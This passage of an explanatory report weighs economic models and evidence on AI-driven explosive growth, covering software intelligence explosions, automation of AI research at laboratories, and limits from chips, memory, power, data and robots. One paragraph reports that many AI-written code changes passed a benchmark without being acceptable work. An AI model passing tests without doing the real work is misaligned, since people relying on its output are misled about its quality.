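Several of GATE's omissions make growth too fast. In the model, firms start using AI as soon as it can do a task and is worth running, with no time for new software, training or changes to how people work. AI can also do physical work without robots, so a program can replace a bricklayer. The model leaves out market power too, though a company with few competitors might keep its prices high and supply fewer digital workers than the model's planner would. The *GATE* paper also acknowledges that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. This limit could matter, because full automation needs about 10^30 FLOP even with the largest gains from software and longer thinking that the default settings allow.

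The economist Ben Golub, in a review that Epoch AI published, praised the model's treatment of chips and algorithms but questioned its fixed ρ. AI that does routine work can make experienced staff more valuable at first, and later replace or supervise them. He suspects that some of the model's general conclusions might change if ρ changed over time or varied across the economy. This matters because Potlogea and Ho rely on the model for general conclusions, not exact numbers. Golub also doubts that companies necessarily do too little AI research, since they ignore both the benefits and the risks it creates for others. Competition for a dominant position could also make them invest too much.

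Other omissions make growth too slow. Productivity outside AI never improves in GATE, so a million digital scientists could not invent a better battery or a cheaper way to build houses. All the growth comes from adding workers and capital, and the model leaves out the increasing returns behind the strongest theoretical case for an explosion. The *GATE* paper explains that if AI could improve productivity in general, output would often head towards infinity, making the best plan very hard to calculate.

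Some AI researchers also expect AI to improve its own algorithms very quickly without much new hardware or economic growth. GATE practically excludes this. It gives research spending an exponent of 0.14, so doubling the pace of software progress takes about 140 times as much spending. Potlogea and Ho say that software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by roughly 1,000%. By default, software efficiency initially grows at 70% a year, well below the later estimate of a tenfold gain between 2022 and 2024.

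Potlogea and Ho take criticism from both directions as a reason for moderate confidence. They think anyone who puts the chance of explosive growth this century below 1% or above 99% is probably miscalibrated. They are especially puzzled by economists who are sure it will not happen, and mention Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years. GATE is a fair reply to economists who accept rapid automation but expect bottlenecks to cancel its effects. But Acemoglu's estimate covers a single decade, and much of the disagreement over so short a period is about how many tasks AI will automate, which GATE takes as an assumption.

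GATE leaves out better batteries and self-improving algorithms, which would raise growth, but it also leaves out the installation, construction and robots that firms need to put such advances to use. Because the advances would raise output only after firms had put them to use, accounting for both omissions would lower the model's figure for 2027, even if it raised growth in later decades.

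## Data and experiments as limits on AI that improves AI

The fastest scenarios for explosive growth begin inside AI laboratories, where AI takes over the research that improves AI. Each new system does more research than the last, and capabilities improve rapidly before the wider economy has changed much. Researchers call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion if it needs no extra chips. The feedback loop is most likely to be fast in software, because factories take time to produce better hardware.

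### The loop and its condition

Better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then find still better algorithms. But improvements also get harder to find, and laboratories have already made some of the easiest ones, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Whether progress speeds up depends on the returns to research, *r*. This is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

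Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If *r* is 1.4, doubling the research effort makes the software 2.6 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.6 times as many researchers. That is more than enough to double the effort again, so progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.7, the software becomes only 1.6 times as efficient. The AI workforce grows too slowly to make up for the rising difficulty, so progress slows down.

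Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write the speed of software progress as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *b*) × *E*^λ

where *A* is the efficiency of the software, *E* is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* then changes in proportion to *A*^(λ − *b*), so it rises if λ is greater than *b*. Since *r* equals λ ÷ *b*, this is the same as saying that *r* must be above 1.

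The condition is stricter than the one for a fully automated economy, where any positive returns to research were enough because extra output also paid for more machines. When AI improves AI on a fixed stock of chips, the hardware doesn't grow in this way.

The table starts with efficiency doubling in 4.5 months, the recent pace that Chan and colleagues use, and sets *b* at 1.

| Returns to research (*r*) | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine |
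|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 10 months | 24 months | 9 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 0.5 months | 1.4 years |

### How soon progress could be ten times faster

Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate that AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 1.5 years of full automation if nothing else slowed it. They use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three fields of AI research, with central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for *b*, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

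The evidence for these values is thin. The 90% intervals for *r* run from 0.38 to 3.2 across the three fields, and only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also concluded that AI software was probably improving fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. But the historical estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so they may overstate *r* by attributing gains to research that depended on more chips. Most of them also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including these would raise *r*.

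A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is surprising because researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. With the same *r*, reaching the tenfold pace would take almost two years if λ were 1, and about 2.7 years if it were 0.7, the exponent in Davidson's 2023 model.

The calculation may also underestimate the speed of progress, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any immediate jump when AI replaces human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI took no more computing power to run than today's systems, one leading developer's chips could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

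Taken literally, the equation implies that efficiency becomes infinite about 19 months after full automation, two months after progress becomes ten times faster. Chan and colleagues accept that real constraints would slow progress before then. The tenfold result therefore occurs close to the point where the model stops making sense.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

AI does not yet do all the research, but partial automation could be enough if it had a strong effect on progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, test this by multiplying three quantities:

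- the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%;
- the increase in research effort from AI that is one point more capable;
- the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms.

If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without additional people or chips.

The calculation measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. The first quantity is about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index, so the loop sustains itself if each additional point makes research about 15% more productive.

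Anthropic's Claude models provide a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

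Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over 16 points would be a gain of only 4% per point, so on this evidence the loop was not yet strong enough.

But the result depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold each year. With that figure, the formula gives a threshold of about 7%, which is below the gain reported by Anthropic's staff but above METR's figures. The 9% is also an average, and the effect of each point has probably increased. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests AI had become much more useful to its researchers, but it also means research inputs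 were growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower the returns.

### Efficiency and capability

Many models assume that enough weak researchers can replace one excellent researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that such models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence.

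Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work each unit of computing power does on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does more of the tasks it can already do, but people still have to do the rest, which slows the research down. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour does not grow.

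Tadepalli estimates returns for capability from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still requires people. After removing the part of this progress that came from bigger computers, he gets returns of 3.45, well above the required 1.

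Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. The computing power needed for a fixed task fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff grew by a factor of about 2.4, which gives returns of 1.07. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in his result, more than all the other inputs together, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

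### What the laboratories measure

In March 2026 AI carried out 1% of Anthropic's research and development work by itself, with only broad human oversight. By August the share had reached 26%, Chan and colleagues report. To calculate these shares, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, according to Tadepalli, so outsiders cannot examine the individual ratings. AI's share of Anthropic's approved code also rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

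If AI really did 26% of the research tasks alone and the staff moved to the others, research effort would rise by a factor of at least 1.35. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, the factor would be at most 2.2, even with unlimited AI labour. The pace of discovery would probably rise by less, because researchers duplicate work and many ideas need experiments.

Anthropic's figures also cast doubt on the high capability returns in Tadepalli's model. His central inputs imply that the share of work that requires people shrinks by 92% a year. At Anthropic, the share that AI had not taken over fell from 99% to 74% in five months, or by about 50% a year. At this slower rate, his formula gives capability returns of just under 1 instead of 3.45. The comparison is rough, because staff may not yet hand over everything that AI can do and five months is a short period. But it suggests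 that METR's self-contained tasks are easier to automate than the work of a laboratory.

Other measurements show AI doing well on some parts of research and poorly on others. Cunningham and colleagues describe tests of research decisions in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

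### When other industries join the loop

Studies of a software explosion usually hold the number of chips fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes two more kinds of feedback. Progress in one field of research helps others, as when better chips speed up software research, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an account of the work in World Commerce Review, growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

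In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and 5% of other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which the model's growth becomes infinite. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough.

This makes an eventual explosion easier to reach, because the software loop no longer has to sustain itself alone. It matters much less for a forecast about 2027. The simulation starts from full automation of software research, which has not happened, and six years after that would be well into the 2030s. The result also depends on fast automation in the other sectors, which has been slow in Jones and Tonetti's historical record.

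### Computing power for experiments

An AI researcher usually has to test an idea by training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If the number of researchers multiplies but the number of chips does not, the researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

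How much this matters depends on how easily researchers can replace computing power, for example by thinking longer before each experiment. Suppose researchers account for a third of research costs and computing for two thirds, roughly the split that Cunningham and colleagues cite for training AI models. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1, a thousand times as many researchers would raise research effort tenfold. If it is 0.5, an unlimited number of researchers would raise research effort by only 50%.

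In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power from changes in their relative prices. Their results range from easy substitution to nearly fixed proportions, because nobody knows how large a useful experiment has to be. If small experiments remain informative, laboratories can run many of them on the same chips. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible.

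If experiments have to keep growing, better algorithms do not let a laboratory do more of them, because the algorithms make experiments and full-sized training runs more efficient by the same proportion. With a fixed number of chips, the laboratory can still do only ten experiments at a tenth of the size of its largest run.

There is good evidence both for and against relying on small experiments. Researchers have long used small models to predict how larger ones will perform, and with more work they may get better at it. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains at high computing power than at low, so researchers who test only small models could underrate the next such idea. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for initial training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and only 1.5-fold at small ones. If many improvements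 help only on bigger computers, software progress would slow once the number of chips stopped growing.

Laboratories could help settle the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, asking managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The total capacity of AI chips has been doubling about every seven months, and while that growth continues, a laboratory need not rely on software alone.

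### Experiments that take time

Some steps have to happen in sequence, however many chips there are. A large training run can take three months or more, which is longer than the 2.6 months that the third doubling of efficiency takes in the earlier table with *r* at 1.4. Ord shows that growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if the time for each cycle of AI improving AI shrinks towards zero. If every generation of AI took three months to build, progress could still be extremely fast, but it would not head towards infinity at any finite date.

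Developers can shorten the cycle by improving a model repeatedly after its initial training or by making training itself more efficient. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence of the limits of either approach.

Coordination sets another limit. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory that keeps adding engineers. However many it added, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, implement and test possible improvements, probably several times over. Copies of an AI model have some advantages over human researchers, since they can share code and results without years of training, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working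 with Niels Bohr.

According to Trammell, the outcome depends on how quickly laboratories get better at dividing up research:

- If this ability grows at least as fast as the AI workforce, the standard forecast is unchanged.
- If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it grows only fast enough for ordinary exponential progress, automation may raise the pace without making it accelerate indefinitely.

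Hardly anyone has tried to measure which case applies. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see at what size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, so his argument is mainly about when it will happen.

### Human text

Language models first learn from human-written text, mostly from the internet. Computing power for training has grown four- or fivefold a year. If developers use the increase equally for larger models and more text, they need about twice as much text each year, but the supply of human-written text grows more slowly. Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and co-authors that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. This shortage would not hold back models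 trained in 2027, but it could slow a longer acceleration.

Laboratories can partly replace new text by selecting the best of what they have, by having AI write training material, and by finding algorithms that learn more from each page. Anson Ho and colleagues argue that most past progress in algorithms came from learning more from each page, which would make a text shortage matter less. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the apparent progress in algorithms came from better data. If he is right, AI researchers would have to keep producing better data as well as better code.

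Cunningham and colleagues think filtering internet text probably gives a one-time gain. They are more hopeful about specialised material for later training, since laboratories can buy or generate more of it and AI may automate this work. But laboratories publish so little about their spending on data that the cost of continuing to do this is unknown.

### Tasks with answers that can be checked

In mathematics and programming, a model can generate its own training data. It attempts a problem, a computer checks the answer, and the model learns from the attempts that succeed. Tests of a program can run in seconds, so collecting the data is fast and needs few people. Much of the recent progress in both fields has come from this approach. It also suits AI research, where an agent can change a training program and measure whether the result improves.

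Even in programming, AI can pass a test without doing useful work. In a March 2026 study cited by Chan and colleagues, Whitfill and co-authors found that many AI-written code changes that passed a standard benchmark would not have been accepted into the projects they were written for. Recent models generally do better on well-defined optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging. An automated check can confirm that a program runs faster, but checking automatically whether a research direction is worth two years of work is much harder.

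Many jobs give feedback that is late or ambiguous. A negotiator may not learn for years whether a contract was good, and the result also depends on events nobody controlled. Expert judgements can stand in for the real outcome, but they are slow to collect, and people may struggle to judge or demonstrate work better than their own. AI could help design new training exercises for such jobs. Cunningham and colleagues say researchers are only beginning to learn how to build these exercises well.

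### Physical work, workplace knowledge and slow trials

A robot that learns from physical practice has to do the work to produce the data, so the time needed to collect it depends on how many robots already exist. Suppose training required 100 million hours of practice. A thousand robots working around the clock would take more than eleven years to collect that much data, while 100,000 would take about six weeks. Simulation can replace some of this practice, but only if the simulator accurately reproduces the relevant details, such as how a wet cable bends.

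Knowledge of how a particular workplace operates is also scarce. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated before most other work, partly because AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows. A hospital or building firm has far fewer records of how its staff handle unusual cases. It could collect more by using AI under supervision and correcting the AI's mistakes, so wider use would gradually produce better data. But a task that comes up once a year gives each firm only one example a year.

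Experiments in biology and medicine often take a fixed amount of time. Suppose a new drug takes two years of laboratory research and eight years of testing in people. If AI made the laboratory research ten times faster, the total would fall only from 10 years to 8.2. Computer simulations can help researchers choose better candidates and run fewer failed trials, but researchers need enough real results before they can trust a simulation to show what a drug does to patients after five years.

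MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but they too expect that progress to be uneven. They think it will speed up most in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and less in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

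### From better AI to more output

AI could become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at most paid work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output, and think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. AI can improve AI through quick, checkable tasks, while work in the wider economy depends more on kinds of data that are slow to collect. Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress, for instance if AI researchers discovered algorithms that learn a new job from very few examples.

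A laboratory can also buy more chips for the loop without a booming economy, using its own growing revenue or money from investors who expect future profits. Research could therefore accelerate for some time with little change in GWP.

In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years.

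Timing makes a large effect on output in 2027 even less likely. Suppose a laboratory fully automated its research on 1 January 2027 and progress followed the calculation by Chan and colleagues. Its software would become about 13 times as efficient during the year, compared with about 6 times at the current pace, and progress would not be ten times faster until mid-2028. The output of goods and services would rise only after customers adopted the new systems. A model finished in December would add almost nothing to that year's GWP, however capable it was.

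## Chips, power, factories and robots as limits

However good an AI model is, it needs chips and electricity, and people or machines must do the physical part of the work. Raising world output quickly by building more of everything would be hard. If it takes $3 of capital to produce $1 of annual output, as in the earlier example of an automated economy, 30% more output requires about $115 trillion of additional buildings and equipment. Replacing what wears out costs almost $20 trillion more. The total exceeds the $128 trillion that the world produces in a year and is about four times what it invests.

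Output can therefore jump 30% in a single year only if existing machines produce much more than they do now, or if new investment goes into capital that yields far more than average.

### Chips, packaging and memory

Three stages of production limited the supply of AI chips in 2026. Fabrication plants, or fabs, print the processors' circuits onto silicon wafers, other factories make the memory, and advanced packaging joins the two.

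In September, TSMC could not meet demand for its most advanced processes, 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre, or for CoWoS, a packaging method widely used for AI chips, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. The company expects sales to grow by 44% in 2026 and plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It has nearly 20 fab projects under way and expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). But a new fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan will not start mass production until the first half of 2027, and one in Arizona will not start until the third quarter. Another Tainan fab, which TSMC added because demand exceeded its plans, will open in 2028.

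TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in October that CoWoS packaging was still in short supply despite large capacity additions every year (NOWnews, *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*, 2026). The research firm DIGITIMES expects 26 million high-end AI accelerators to ship in 2027, and TSMC to package 86% of them. TSMC's customers would need about 180,000 CoWoS wafers a month. Other companies can take some of the overflow, and DIGITIMES expects demand for ASE's and Amkor's similar packaging to reach 5.5 times its 2026 level (聯合新聞網, *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導*).

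Memory will probably stay scarce the longest. SK Hynix, the second-largest memory maker, expects the shortage to last through 2030 and has committed more than half its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). Its chief executive called 2027 the "worst year" of the shortage (Roach, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*, 2026). Micron has sold over 75% of its planned production for fiscal 2027, and Samsung expects deficits through 2028 (The Tribune, *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028*, 2026). A $13 billion SK Hynix plant will not open until 2030 (Root.cz, *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*, 2026).

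Memory makers such as SK Hynix profit when people expect shortages to last. TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026) points out that they need to reassure investors that AI isn't a bubble. But customers have signed contracts for years ahead, which is better evidence of a lasting shortage than the companies' forecasts.

The chip industry's revenue can grow faster than its output. SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than four times its level a year earlier, and about 80% of it was operating profit. Its factories take years to build, so it cannot have quadrupled its physical output in a year. Much of the increase must have come from higher prices, which real GWP leaves out. Manufacturers have also increased AI memory production partly by switching lines from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth kind that AI chips use, which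 leaves less for phones and computers.

Even if AI companies cannot buy all the chips they want, there may still be enough to change the economy. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimates in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) that a server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 full-time workers if its software used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. At that rate, the 26 million AI chips expected in 2027 could do the work of about 420 million people. If AI needed ten times as much computation per worker, the figure would be about 42 million. Plausible estimates of the brain's computation span a factor of 10,000, so the limit that chips place on output depends more on the efficiency of the software than on the number of chip factories.

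### Power and construction

Binder estimates that an eight-chip server needs about 12 kilowatts, though the newest chips draw more. At 12 kilowatts per server, 26 million accelerators running at once would draw 39 gigawatts, about as much as 39 large nuclear reactors produce. That is a little over 1% of the world's average electricity use of roughly 3,500 gigawatts.

The world can easily generate 1% more electricity, but the AI industry needs it at a few sites and within months. Each site needs a grid connection, large transformers and often new gas turbines. Transformers and turbines of this size are specialised equipment, which Binder says takes over a year to deliver, compared with weeks for standard machinery. Permits and official pauses on new grid connections can cause further delay.

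The evidence on how far behind schedule data centres are is mixed. Ganglani reports that SK Hynix's shares fell by half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared that construction bottlenecks would slow AI spending. But NOWnews reports that TSMC sent a team to American cloud companies to check on construction and power supplies, and the team came back reassured. TSMC's interest in selling chips could bias its judgement, but it would also lose a lot of money if it built fabs for customers who could not power the chips.

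Construction times for other kinds of factory vary widely between countries. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) say construction usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, where the fastest possible time is 6 to 9 months, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Building a factory of that kind takes about 2,000 people, so a booming industry can find enough labour by hiring from others.

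Without robots, a shortage of skilled builders would stop an economy-wide investment boom well before the world ran out of money to pay for it. Construction accounts for about half the value of productive capital in Binder's American data. If the world tried to invest four times as much, it would need roughly four times as many electricians, welders and crane operators, as well as the steel and concrete for them to use. Training those workers and building the steel mills and cement works would take time.

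### Manual work and the robots of 2026

Physical work probably accounts for about half of the world's labour income. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of American GDP. If workers receive 60% to 70% of GDP, physical work makes up the remaining 44% to 52% of American labour income. The world's share may be somewhat higher because poorer countries have proportionally more manual workers, but low wages in those countries limit the difference. World labour income is about $50 trillion a year, which would put pay for physical work at $25 trillion or more.

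Physical work and equipment limit what purely cognitive AI can add to output, both in Jones and Tonetti's estimates and under Davidson's looser sixfold ceiling. Growth therefore depends heavily on how soon robots can do manual work.

In April 2026, Denain and Rivière judged that most humanoid robots could do little useful work, and that people bought them mainly for research or marketing. Other robots are more useful but do a narrower range of tasks. The wheeled robots in the table are mostly vacuum cleaners.

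| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 64,000 robots in 2026. Denain and Rivière distrust this trend because it starts from so few machines. RoboFab, a humanoid factory owned by the American company Agility, was designed for 10,000 robots a year but makes between 150 and 500.

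Reducers, the sets of gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, would run out before any other part. A typical humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If every suitable reducer went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. Suppliers' expansion plans should at least quadruple that by 2030. Robots with very dexterous hands need several times as many reducers, although better software sometimes makes up for simple hands. Some robots can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with plain grippers.

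### Whether costly physical tasks keep people essential

Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people do without thinking, such as catching a slipping plate, can take far more computation than a hard maths problem. Bara uses it to argue that machines will take over cognitive work long before physical work. The remaining physical tasks then become the bottleneck, and people keep doing them as long as their labour costs less than the machines.

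In Bara's numerical example, an hour of manual work takes 10^21 operations, ten million times as many as an hour of cognitive work. With computing power growing by 22% a year, machines take over the cognitive work of his small economy after 11.5 years and the manual work after 92 years.

The 92-year figure comes from a unit error. Bara cites an estimate that the world's AI chips could perform about 10^22 operations *per second* in 2025, but the example uses this as their capacity *per year*, which understates it by a factor of about 31 million, the number of seconds in a year. With the correct figure, the physical work becomes automatable after about six years.

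The example also covers only half a million workers. For two billion manual workers, the wait would be about 47 years if computing power grew by 22% a year, but only about eight years if it kept doubling every seven months, as it has recently. Bara's figure for manual work is also near the top of his range. The cost of computation could delay the automation of manual work by years, but the corrected numbers don't support a delay of most of a century. A shortage of robot bodies and robot training data is a better reason to expect people to remain essential for some time.

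### The industrial explosion

If robots could do manual work, they could build more robots and the factories that make them. Researchers at Forethought call the resulting rapid growth an industrial explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that it would probably follow once AI could do the work of human researchers. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year, which is similar to a less detailed estimate published in 2025 by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought.

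Binder has to assume in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that machines can do both physical and cognitive work. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job would have the spatial reasoning and real-time control to operate a robot. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so the machinery has long been good enough when someone competent controls it.

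The robots would also be cheap. At a wage of $30 an hour, a $30,000 robot working around the clock would replace $720 of labour a day and pay for itself in six weeks. At an Indian wage of about $2.50 an hour, it would pay for itself in about 16 months, which is still a short payback period for a machine. These figures leave out the costs of repairs, electricity and computing.

To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder uses American government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He replaces the workers with robots and computers, and then looks for the fastest growth rate that every industry could sustain at once:

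*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* lists the output of each industry, *Ax* is what the industries use as materials and energy, *Dx* is what replaces worn-out capital, and *gKx* is the new capital they need to grow at the rate *g*. These three uses take all the output, so none is left for people to consume.

Suppose the economy had only one industry, which needed 60 cents of capital for each $1 of annual output. Producing that $1 would use up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of replacement equipment. The remaining 45 cents would go into new capital, so the capital stock would grow by 75% a year.

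Much of the difference from ordinary growth comes from reinvesting all output. The automated economy described earlier grew by 3% a year when people saved 25% of output, and would grow by 28% if they saved all of it. Binder gets higher rates because his economy also concentrates on machinery, metals and construction, and because its factories run for longer hours. The table shows his results after allowing for mining costs and construction delays. "Emergency" hours are those that manufacturers think they could sustain in a national emergency.

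| Use of output | Working hours of plants | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reinvested | Emergency | 1.2 years | 80% |
| All reinvested | Around the clock | 9 months | 159% |
| Part consumed | Emergency | 2.2 years | 38% |
| Part consumed | Around the clock | 1.2 years | 77% |

These rates apply to an economy that has already rebuilt itself for fast growth. The present economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder estimates that if AGI arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again, which is growth of 19% a year at first and 41% a year afterwards. So even with AGI and heavy investment, this part of the economy would stay below the 30% growth threshold for the first few years. Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive in the short run, as investors outbid everyone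 else for machinery and builders.

### Ten doublings

A small robot workforce can double many times before it matters much. If robots do 0.1% as much manual work as people and their number doubles every year, they will do about as much as people after ten years, because ten doublings multiply their number by 1,024.

| Year | Robots' work as a share of people's | Growth of all manual work in that year |
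|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% | 2% |
| 7 | 13% | 6% |
| 8 | 26% | 11% |
| 9 | 51% | 20% |
| 10 | 102% | 34% |

The total amount of manual work does not grow by more than 30% in a year until the tenth year. If the number of robots doubled every six months, this would take five years.

Even the starting point of 0.1% is some way off. If two billion people do manual work and a robot running day and night can replace four of them, replacing 0.1% of these workers would take 500,000 capable robots. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, and those could not do most manual jobs.

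If robots became good enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Ten million would do the work of 40 million people, or 2% of the world's manual workers. They assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they leave out the effect of robots helping to build other robots. They also count only humanoids, although self-driving excavators and robotic arms could do much of the same work.

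### Objections to the industrial explosion

Binder accepts that some tasks may stay with people. He argues that if machines can do 19 out of 20 tasks, the displaced workers can move to the last one, and output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. This is the lower bound from Davidson's task model with 95% automation, and it holds only if the displaced workers can do the remaining task.

Chips could be a tighter constraint than Binder assumes. In the discussion under *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, one reader argues that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year may be very hard, however much money is available. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but says he has not studied them in detail. Memory makers expect shortages until 2030, so the reader's worry is reasonable for the first years of a boom.

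Weak demand could also limit growth. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) argues that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would exceed what people wanted to buy and profits would collapse. This objection is strong against an economy that mostly makes machines for making machines. Binder, like Erdil and Besiroglu, answers that most people are still far from the living standards of the rich. He adds that countries and companies would build to keep up with their rivals.

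Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, which gives goods less weight as they become cheaper. His results therefore do not directly show that growth would be explosive as this debate defines it.

Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This is fair. The calculation is a response to people who think factories and raw materials could never expand so quickly, but it assumes full automation, and Binder acknowledges that economists who predict slow growth may be right that full automation will not happen.

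### More output from existing machines

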